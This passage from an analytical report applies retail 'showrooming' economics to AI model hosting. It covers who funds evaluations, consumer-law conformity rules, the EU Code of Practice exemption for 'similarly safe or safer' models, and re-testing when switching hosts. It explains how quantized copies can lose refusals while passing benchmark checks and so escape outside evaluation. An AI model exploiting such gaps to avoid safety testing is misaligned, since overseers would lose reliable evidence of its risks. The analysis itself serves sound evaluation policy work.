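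The result on books could have another explanation. Bookshops tend to open where people read a lot, and those people also buy more books online. Saruya and Sullivan adjusted for this using customers' incomes, neighbourhoods and the kinds of websites they visited. Before the adjustment, people near more bookshops seemed more likely to buy a book online, but afterwards they seemed less likely. If the adjustment didn't fully account for people's taste for reading, that taste could also explain part of the remaining effect on Amazon.

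Gensler, Neslin and Verhoef surveyed 556 people for *The Showrooming Phenomenon* and found that larger expected savings were linked to more showrooming, as were factors unrelated to price. The University of Groningen's summary, *More sales staff on the shop floor best antidote to showrooming* (2017), names extra staff as the best remedy, so spending more on service can keep customers from buying elsewhere.

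When shops close, some of their sales disappear instead of moving online. *The Substitutability between Brick-and-Mortar Stores and e-Commerce* (Götz, Herold and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the falling number of German bookshops explains between 26% and 55% of the drop in book sales from 2014 to 2017. This supports the theory's claim that displays create sales, though it doesn't show that free riding closed the shops. In America, *Impact of Competitor Store Closures on a Major Retailer* (Akturk and Ketzenberg, 2022) found that a department store chain gained sales near competitors' closed shops, both in its own shops and online. The online gains included products that people like to examine in person before buying.

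### Showrooms that the seller owns

Free riding isn't a problem for a company that owns both the showroom and the website. Warby Parker, an American company that first sold glasses online, opened showrooms where customers could try on frames and order them for delivery. Bell, Gallino and Moreno compared areas within 30 miles of a new showroom with similar areas further away. Kellogg Insight's *Online Brands Show Their Stuff Offline* (2014) reports that total sales near a showroom rose by about 10%, and website sales rose too.

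Warby Parker also posted customers free frames to try at home. After a showroom opened, fewer people nearby ordered these frames, and a larger share of those who did went on to buy. *Offline Showrooms in Omnichannel Retail*, the published version of the study, explains that the showrooms attracted the customers who cost more to serve, and that returns fell. Part of the showrooms' financial benefit therefore came from lower costs elsewhere in the business, a saving that an independent shop could not have made for itself.

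### Who pays for tests of AI models

The developer of an open-weight model is in a similar position to the shop. It pays for the model's evaluation before release, and other hosts can then advertise the same results without paying for the tests. Some of those hosts charge less than the developer. The retail models describe shops, so applying them to AI developers is an inference.

The direct cost of checking a host can be small. A full run of Moonshot AI's test for Kimi hosts takes about 15 hours on 16 chips, or 240 chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, one run costs about $480, and testing 13 hosts every month would cost about $75,000 a year. When Moonshot tests another company's service, it doesn't need to run the model itself, but it may have to pay that company for the tokens. Designing the tests and tracing faults takes skilled staff and probably costs far more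 than the computing.

Moonshot bears only part of this cost. A host that uses early access to a new model to find faults on its own machines pays for that work itself. Moonshot helps the developers of vLLM, SGLang and KTransformers, a similar program, fix the causes of the faults. Every host that installs the corrected software benefits, including those that contributed nothing and those that serve other companies' models.

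Whether a developer will pay for a test depends on how much of the benefit it keeps. Suppose a test costs $100,000 and brings in enough new customers to raise the combined profits of the developer and all other hosts by $300,000. A developer that makes 40% of the sales gains $120,000, so it has reason to pay. One that makes 20% gains only $60,000, so it has no reason to pay, even though the total benefit is three times the cost.

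Outside auditors also need funding. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and free tokens. Its published list contains 15 evaluation reports, from March 2023 to September 2026. Twelve involved the developer, and the other three covered open-weight models in the DeepSeek and Qwen families.

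An auditor can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission, but then it probably has to find the computing power itself. For a closed model, the developer can supply both the access and the tokens. An auditor that refuses payment has one less reason to please the developer, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms if it needs early access to the next model. Even with free tokens, it needs someone else to pay its staff.

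### Where testing differs from a shop display

A published test result can help a thousand firms as easily as one, whereas a shop assistant who spends half an hour with one customer can't spend it with another. Charging firms to read the result would only put some of them off, but the test still costs money, so the worry is that nobody will run it. In this respect, a test is more like Chevalier's online review than a demonstration in a shop.

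Trying out a model also differs from visiting a display because nearly every host, including the cheap ones, lets customers do it for the price of the tokens, just as Levi Strauss's discounters have their own fitting rooms. A customer who tests the model on the developer's service and then moves could have run the same trial at the new host. Expensive tests, such as an auditor's search for dangerous abilities, are hard to repeat, so hosts are more likely to free ride on those.

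A developer may also want other companies to host its model, because more hosts can bring the model to more customers, some of whom may later buy the developer's newer models or support. Warby Parker's showrooms and the retailers in Saruya and Sullivan's data show that one channel can increase sales in another, but in each case the same company owned both channels. An open-weight developer is less certain to gain, because it earns nothing directly from another host's sales unless the licence or a contract provides for it.

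Bad hosts can also damage the developer's reputation. Moonshot fears that users who get poor answers will blame the model when the host is at fault. Retail has a similar problem when a brand is sold in shops known for poor goods, and Klein notes that the manufacturer can usually solve it by refusing to supply those shops. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because the host already has the weights.

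In showrooming, the shop loses money, but the customer still gets the television they examined. With AI, the customer may lose the most. Suppose a firm saves $5,000 a year by moving its assistant to a cheaper host, but the way the new host handles tool calls causes 400 more wrong orders a year, at $50 each. The firm is $15,000 a year worse off, while the developer loses only the profit on one customer. The greater danger may therefore be that people rely on a test that no longer applies, and protecting only the developer's sales would not help them.

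### Remedies

The AI versions of these remedies, and the judgements in the table, are inferences from retail.

| Remedy | Possible form for AI | Does it protect the developer's income? | Does it help the customer get what was tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price matching | The developer matches the cheapest host's price | Partly | Yes, if the customer stays |
| Exclusive products | The developer keeps the weights or some features to itself | Yes | Only on the developer's service |
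| Display fees | Hosts pay the developer towards its tests | Yes | No |
| Certified hosts | Hosts have to pass a test to appear on a list | Not directly | Yes, until the host changes something |
| Shared funding | Customers, hosts and developers split the cost of tests | It lowers the developer's costs | Only if the tests cover each host |

If the shop in the television example matches the online price for the 40 customers who would have left, it earns $10 from each of them. Its total rises from $2,400 to $2,800, still less than the $4,000 it spends on the display. If all 100 customers asked for the lower price, it would earn only $1,000. Mehra, Kumar and Raju find that profits fall at first as more customers ask for a match, but then rise. According to their appendix, matching pays off once the share of customers who ask passes a threshold. The example can't show this rise because it keeps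 both prices fixed, whereas the sellers in their model can change them.

A developer that matched the cheapest host's price would keep more customers on the service they had tested, so their results would not have to transfer to another host. But it would have less money for testing, and its costs might be higher than the host's. It could reasonably refuse to match the price of a quantized copy, just as a shop can refuse to match the price of a product with a different model number.

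A shop can offer exclusive products by becoming the only seller of a known brand or by creating its own brand. Mehra, Kumar and Raju find that a store brand works better against showrooming when the product has few features that customers can judge online. If customers don't showroom, the known brand is better.

Until September 2002, the toy maker Playmobil was the only company that sold its toys online. Chevalier notes that it charged the full recommended price, and that retailers offered large discounts once it let them sell online. A developer that keeps its weights closed has similar control over who sells the model and can recover the cost of testing through its prices. A developer of open weights can still keep useful parts of its service private, as Moonshot did with the Enforcer. This gives customers a reason to stay with the developer, but it makes test results from one channel harder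 to apply to another.

**Display fees.** A manufacturer can pay a shop for displaying its products even if the customer buys elsewhere. Gundlach and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at the American insurer Allstate. When it began selling online, Allstate paid local agents 2% on online sales in their area for serving those customers, compared with their usual 10% commission.

The developer of an open-weight model also pays to test it, so the money would have to come from the hosts. If other hosts sold $5 million of a model's output a year, a 2% fee would raise $100,000. Chevalier argues that a manufacturer can pay for a website's product information more easily than for a shop's advice, because the website's work is mostly a fixed cost and easy to check. A published test has the same advantages. But the developer would need a licence that required the fee, and some hosts might choose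 a free model instead.

**Certified hosts.** Many manufacturers sell only through authorised retailers. *No free rides?*, by the economics consultancy Oxera, describes how limiting the number of retailers and giving them a larger margin can help them pay for advice and samples. Manufacturers can also refuse to honour a warranty on goods bought from unauthorised sellers. Amazon sold Sony electronics for years before it became an authorised retailer in June 2002. Sony said it didn't have to honour its standard warranty on such sales, though Amazon told Chevalier that it would honour the terms itself.

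Moonshot has promised to keep a public ranking of how accurately hosts run its models, which is a step towards certification. Customers can use it to avoid the worst hosts, and hosts that score badly have a reason to fix their software. A certificate would be more useful if it named the endpoint and the date, required regular retests, and made the host compensate customers when its service fell short. An independent certifier would also be easier to trust than Moonshot, which competes with the hosts it ranks.

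Suppose a test costs $100,000 and 50 firms each value it at $5,000. No firm would pay for it alone, but together they value it at $250,000 and could split the cost at $2,000 each. However, a firm that expects the other 49 to pay can save its $2,000 and read the results anyway. Sharing the results only with firms that pay would solve this, but it would also keep them from everyone else who could use them at no extra cost.

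A fund could instead publish the general results and give members something extra, such as tests on their own tasks or early warning when an endpoint changes. Hosts might contribute too, since a good result brings them customers, but for the same reason they want to pass. If each host paid the same fee whether it passed or failed, the certifier would have less reason to be lenient. A host that kept failing could still stop paying, so the fund would be safer if most of its money came from customers.

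## Rules for relying on a test done elsewhere

A certifier that listed approved hosts, or a fund that published shared test results, would need a rule for when a result from one endpoint counts for another. Sales law already has such a rule for goods. If a seller shows the buyer a sample, the delivered goods have to match it.

### Samples, display models and trial versions

In the United States, the rule is in section 2-313 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that each state enacts for itself. The New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014) gives New York's wording. A sample or model that forms part of the basis of the bargain creates a warranty that all the goods will match it. So does a description or a factual claim, such as a statement that a television has a 65-inch screen, even if the seller doesn't use the word "warranty"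 or intend to give one. Praise, such as calling it the best television in the shop, creates no warranty.

The British rule, section 14 of the Consumer Rights Act 2015, applies when a consumer agrees to buy goods by reference to a model that they have seen or examined. The goods must match the model, except for any differences brought to the consumer's attention before the contract. The Act's official notes give the example of a customer who looks at a television on the shop floor and receives a boxed one from the stockroom.

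These rules help a customer who inspects and buys in the same shop much more than they help a showroomer, because Best Buy's display set is not a sample that Amazon has offered. The showroomer's protection is Amazon's own description, including the model number, which the delivered set has to match. A host's description of an AI model gives less protection, since the name "Kimi K3" does not specify the precision, the serving software or the default settings.

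Hosted models probably fall outside both rules because their customers receive text over the internet. Goods under the British Act are tangible movable items, as the law firm Taylor Wessing (2015) explains, and section 2-313 also covers only goods.

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/770* (2019) sets rules for digital content and digital services, and it defines digital services broadly enough that a chatbot subscription probably qualifies. Article 8 requires the service to comply with any trial version or preview that the trader made available before the contract. The trader can depart from this only if the consumer was told about the particular difference and expressly and separately accepted it, so a line in the general terms would not be enough.

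The service also has to stay in conformity throughout the contract, and if a fault appears during that time, the trader has to prove that the service did conform. This helps someone who suspects that a model has changed, because proving a change from the outside can take thousands of requests.

Article 19 lets the trader change a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in conformity, on several conditions:

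- The contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it.
- The consumer pays nothing extra.
- The trader informs the consumer clearly.
- If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the trader gives reasonable notice in advance, and the consumer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days.

The right to leave does not apply if the trader lets the consumer keep the old version at no extra cost and that version still conforms. This option resembles the fixed versions that some hosts offer.

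The directive protects only consumers, meaning people acting outside their trade or profession, so it covers someone who pays for a chatbot to use at home but not the shop with the refund assistant. The directive also excludes open-source software if the supplier takes no payment and uses personal data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

The trial must also come from the trader who makes the sale. A consumer who tries a model on its developer's service and then subscribes to a cheaper host cannot hold the host to that trial. Another part of Article 8 may help, because what a consumer can reasonably expect depends partly on public statements by the trader and by companies earlier in the chain of transactions. If a developer advertises a benchmark score and a host sells access to the model, the consumer could argue that the host's version has to match the score. It is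 unclear whether a developer that only published its weights for download belongs to the host's chain of transactions. The host is also not bound by the statement if it shows, for example, that the statement could not have influenced the purchase.

None of these laws settles the auditor's case. An auditor buys nothing, and the developer does not offer the audited version as a sample of what customers will receive. The governments and members of the public who rely on the audit usually have no contract that refers to it. A refund or price cut is also a poor remedy when a safety test no longer applies.

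### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has the rules that come closest to the auditor's problem. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task, and a code of practice supplements it. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, and developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission published the Code on July 10, 2025, and its page still offered only that version in September 2026.

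The safety and security chapter covers only the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with systemic risk. *The EU Code of Practice* (Campos, 2025) puts the threshold at 10^25 calculations in training, about the scale of GPT-4. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

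*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, recognises that one model can have many versions, such as those tuned for different purposes, with different tools, or with different safeguards. These examples don't mention precision, serving software or hosts, but the list is open-ended, so a quantized copy could count as a version. When a developer assesses a model's risk, "the model" generally means all the versions that together create the risk, including the most advanced, the widely used, and those with few or no safeguards. When the developer compares two models, the term means a single version of each.

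Tests under the Code must have external validity, meaning their results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting the test environment and how it differs from real use. This requirement largely overlaps with the third premise of the transfer argument.

Appendix 3.2 requires developers to match the tools and surrounding software that they expect people to use with the model. They must consider the integrations they plan, as well as any they know people already use with similar models, unless they can rule out a similar use. They must also try to draw out the model's abilities at least as well as people who might misuse it could. If attackers would give a model a web browser and 3,000 attempts, a test with no browser and ten attempts falls short.

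Under Appendix 3.4, testers should get the system prompt, earlier test results, computing power, engineering help and adequate access to the model, which can include its internals and the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods. Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra, though the 20 days are an example, not a fixed minimum.

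The Code also requires a developer to update its report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models, if something materially undermines the developer's reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Further training, new tools, more computing time per answer or a new kind of use can all have this effect. If the developer makes such a change deliberately, it has to finish the new risk assessment before it releases the changed model. It can reuse the parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate, and the Code leaves the developer to judge which parts those are.

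### When one assessment can cover another model

Appendix 2 contains the most explicit transfer rule. It lets a developer do less testing on a model that it can treat as "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". Campos, who founded the risk-management organisation SaferAI, gives the example of a company that develops a large, a medium and a small model together. If the company can show that the large model is safe, and it applies similar safeguards to the others, it can spend most of its effort on the large one.

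The reference model has to qualify first, separately for each risk:

1. The developer has fully assessed it, found the risk acceptable and sent the report to the AI Office. Alternatively, the model was on the market before the Code's publication.
2. The developer knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the developer's own models. For another company's model, the same assumption requires access to everything that a full assessment would need, including the weights.
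3. There is no other good reason to think the risk unacceptable.

The alternative in the first condition is generous because it lets a model from early 2025 serve as a reference even if nobody assessed it to the Code's standard, provided that it meets the other two conditions. This is less of a problem now than it was in 2025, because new frontier models are so much more capable that few could qualify as no riskier than a model from that period.

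The new model then has to meet three conditions of its own:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could arise.
2. Its scores on relevant light benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The developer may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk by a material amount, and there is no other good reason to think that the risk is higher.

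Samwald and colleagues also ask for a safety margin to allow for measurement errors and missing information, but they give no number, and the choice matters a great deal. Suppose a developer runs five benchmarks on an exact copy of the reference model, and chance makes each score equally likely to be slightly higher or slightly lower than the reference model's. All five scores would be no higher only about 3% of the time, so without some tolerance nearly every exact copy would fail.

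Suppose each benchmark has 200 questions, both models get about 80% of them right, and the errors are independent. The standard error of the difference between two scores is then 4 points. If the developer accepts a model that scores up to two standard errors, or 8 points, higher than the tested one, an exact copy passes all five benchmarks about 89% of the time. But a version that is truly 4 points better on every benchmark also passes all five about 42% of the time. With 20,000 questions per benchmark, the developer could lower the tolerance to 0.8 points. The exact copy would pass just as often, and the better version would almost always fail. Light benchmarks are cheap to run partly because they are short, so they are poorly suited to a rule that depends on small differences.

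If a model qualifies, its developer does not have to bring in independent outside evaluators before release (Appendix 3.5), give such evaluators free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. The developer still has to justify the comparison to the AI Office. Without a published summary, though, the public may never learn that the model went without outside testing because it resembled another model, or see the evidence for the resemblance.

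The one other exception to outside evaluation is for a developer that searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds no qualified evaluator. It can go ahead, but it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

### Three test cases

The table applies the three conditions for a "similarly safe or safer" model to the kinds of copy that cause problems elsewhere. The judgements are inferences from the text of the Code, not rulings by the AI Office.

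| Condition | Quantized copy | Same weights at a cheaper host | Version with fewer safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No materially different way for the risk to arise | Probably met | Met if the host's filters and monitoring are as good | Probably not met |
| Benchmark scores no higher | Usually met | Usually met | May not be met, since fewer refusals can raise scores |
| No known difference that materially raises the risk | Depends on its refusals | Depends on the host's safeguards | Usually not met |

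The rule could most easily go wrong with a quantized copy. Rounding the weights tends to lower benchmark scores or leave them unchanged, so the copy passes the second condition. But in Kadadekar's tests of small models, some four-bit copies kept their general quality while their refusal rate fell by as much as 68 points. A developer that measured such a drop would know that the safeguards differed, so the copy would fail the third condition. The safety margin for missing information is meant to stop developers from avoiding that result by not testing, but the AI Office would have to insist on the margin. A sensible reading is that a developer can't claim the exemption for a quantized copy until it has tested the copy's refusals.

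The Code's commitments fall on the developers that signed it. The cheaper host only runs someone else's published weights, so it is probably not the model's provider and would have no assessment to make or exemption to claim. The developer has to consider how its model reaches the public, which for open weights includes hosts without filters. It has to update its report if new uses materially undermine its earlier conclusion, but it can't make an independent host turn the filters on.

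The conditions also favour lower scores, because a less able model is usually less dangerous, but a customer needs a model that can do the job. A host whose software discards four out of five tool calls could easily be "similarly safe or safer" and still be useless for running a refund assistant.

The version with fewer safeguards will usually fail, as it should. It can still pass for some risks, because each risk is compared separately. For example, removing a filter on sexual content may not affect the risk of cyberattacks. A developer that has fully assessed the unrestricted version and found the risk acceptable can also use that version as the reference for restricted versions of the same weights. This legal rule rests on the same reasoning as the auditor's argument from the less restricted version to the more restricted one.

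The Code binds only some of the companies that develop or sell models. The Commission's list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta is not on the list, and neither are Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, whose open-weight models many independent hosts sell. A developer that places a model on the EU market without signing must still comply with the AI Act, but it can choose another way to show that it does. Microsoft and Amazon sell access to other companies' models, but their signatures presumably cover only the models they provide themselves. The Code places no duties on unofficial resellers or on customers.

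### AEF-1 and the tester's independence

A result is worth transferring only if the original test was sound. AEF-1, a standard for third-party evaluations that Conrad Stosz and colleagues published in 2025, sets minimum conditions for that. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce's launch invitation, *AI Evaluator Forum*, describes the forum as a network of independent evaluation organisations.

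*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the conditions for independent evaluation. Evaluators need at least the freedom to send the model any queries they choose, and ideally access to its internals. They need enough time, and enough computing power to explore and to repeat tests. They also need control over what they test, how they test and how they present the results, and their methods must be transparent.

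An evaluator could meet all of these conditions while testing a checkpoint that the developer never releases, so meeting them does not make a result valid for another channel. A report that meets AEF-1 should still describe the test in enough detail for readers to work out what has changed since.

Adan and colleagues argue that the standard leaves out an earlier question about who controls the resources a test depends on. An evaluator may be free to publish but unable to rerun the test. In a joint exercise by government AI institutes in 2025, Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the main testing, and the published record shows no case of Kenya running a model itself. Adan and colleagues don't conclude that Kenya couldn't have done so, but an evaluator in that position may have to ask someone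 else before checking whether a result still holds at another host.

Adan and colleagues count an evaluator's free tokens from a developer as only partial control, because the developer can withdraw them. The EU Code defines an independent evaluator as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but the definition leaves unclear whether relying on free tokens counts as dependence.

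### A procedure for changing channels

None of these rules covers a firm that has tested a model on one service and wants to use another. The following procedure combines the rules with the measurements of hosts and resellers.

1. Record exactly what was tested.
2. List what differs in the new channel.
3. Repeat the tests that those differences could affect.
4. Decide in advance how large a change is acceptable.
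5. Schedule repeats, and list the events that call for an extra one.

The tester has to set the tolerance before running the repeat tests, even though it comes later in the list. A tester who has already seen a four-point drop will be tempted to set the tolerance at five points.

**Recording the test.** OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "configuration" to mean the exact system and conditions of a test. It recommends reporting the model, reasoning setting, tools, safeguards, budget (including the number of tokens and attempts) and harness, the software that lets a model carry out a task in several steps. OpenAI has an interest in how others test its models, but this advice makes its own results easier to check. For a hosted model, the record should also include the host, endpoint, date, precision, system prompt and every sampling setting. Keeping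 the raw outputs lets the firm compare them with new ones later, even if the original endpoint has closed.

The record should include the token budget because it can change the result as much as the model does. In one UK AISI test of hacking ability that OpenAI cites, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the highest budget.

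**Choosing what to repeat.** Some differences affect only certain kinds of task, so the firm doesn't always have to start again.

| Difference in the new channel | What to test again |
|---|---|
| Lower precision | Long calculations, and refusals |
| Other serving software | Tool calls, output format and complete tasks |
| Shorter input limit | Long documents and conversations |
| Other filters | Harmful requests, and harmless ones that resemble them |
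| New system prompt | Everything |
| More tools, attempts or computing time | Dangerous abilities |
| The host won't disclose its settings | Everything |

METR followed this principle when it moved its tests to a new software framework and expanded its set of tasks. According to OpenAI, METR reported the change and evaluated models again under the new setup. Otherwise, a difference between old and new scores might have come from the change in setup rather than from the models.

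**Setting a tolerance.** Since a short test can easily miss a difference, the firm should ask whether the results rule out a loss larger than it can accept. Suppose accuracy is about 90% on both hosts, and the firm puts n independent questions to each. If the hosts are truly equal, the number needed for an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of m, with 95% confidence, is about

n = 6.2 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / m².

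| Largest acceptable loss | Questions for each host |
|---|---|
| 5 points | About 450 |
| 2 points | About 2,800 |
| 1 point | About 11,100 |

With 450 questions and a tolerance of five points, the new host passes only if its score is at most about 1.7 points below the old host's. The remaining 3.3 points allow for chance. Using the same questions on both hosts usually reduces the number of questions needed, because hard questions then lower both scores.

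An auditor should instead limit how much better the new channel may be at something dangerous, and how much less often it may refuse.

**Scheduling repeats.** Any of the Code's grounds for updating a report should trigger an extra test between the regular ones: more training, new tools, a new use, a serious incident, or a discovery that casts doubt on the original method. A notice in the host's change log should trigger one too.

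Consumer law doesn't give business customers these protections, but they can write some of them into a contract. A host could promise to run the model at a named precision, give advance notice of changes and let the customer leave without penalty, much as Article 19 requires for consumers. The contract could also include the customer's test questions and require the service to score within an agreed tolerance of its trial result. The trial endpoint would then serve as a sample does in a traditional sale, and the host would have to keep matching it. A small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

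### When the saving is worth it

In a hypothetical example, a firm uses 10 billion tokens a month and finds a host that charges $0.30 less per million. Switching would save it $3,000 a month (10,000 × $0.30).

Suppose moving and testing the assistant costs $6,000 once, and the monitoring and repeat tests cost $1,000 a month. The firm is then $2,000 a month better off, before counting any failures, and recovers the initial cost after three months. If an average conversation takes 5,000 tokens, the firm handles 2 million conversations a month. Extra failures at the new host use up the remaining $2,000 at these rates:

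| Cost of one failure | Extra failures that cancel the saving | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 20,000 a month | 1% |
| $1 | 2,000 a month | 0.1% |
| $10 | 200 a month | 0.01% |
| $50 | 40 a month | 0.002% |

The cheaper host saves only 0.15 cents per conversation. The firm can accept a noticeably worse host if a failure only means that a customer has to ask again. But if a failure is a wrongful refund of $50, one extra failure in about 33,000 conversations cancels the saving.

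A test of 2,800 questions would not reveal an increase that small. Even for failures that cost $10 each, the firm would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.01%. Those trials would cost only $300 at 5,000 tokens each and $2 per million tokens, but paying people $0.50 to check each one would cost $15,000, or five months of the full saving. Software could check them first and pass the doubtful ones to a person, but that works only if the software rarely misses a failure.

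The firm could also move only part of the work, sending simple questions to the cheaper host and keeping refunds on the service it tested. It could also require a person or a fixed rule to approve every refund, which would limit the harm from the assistant's mistakes on either host.
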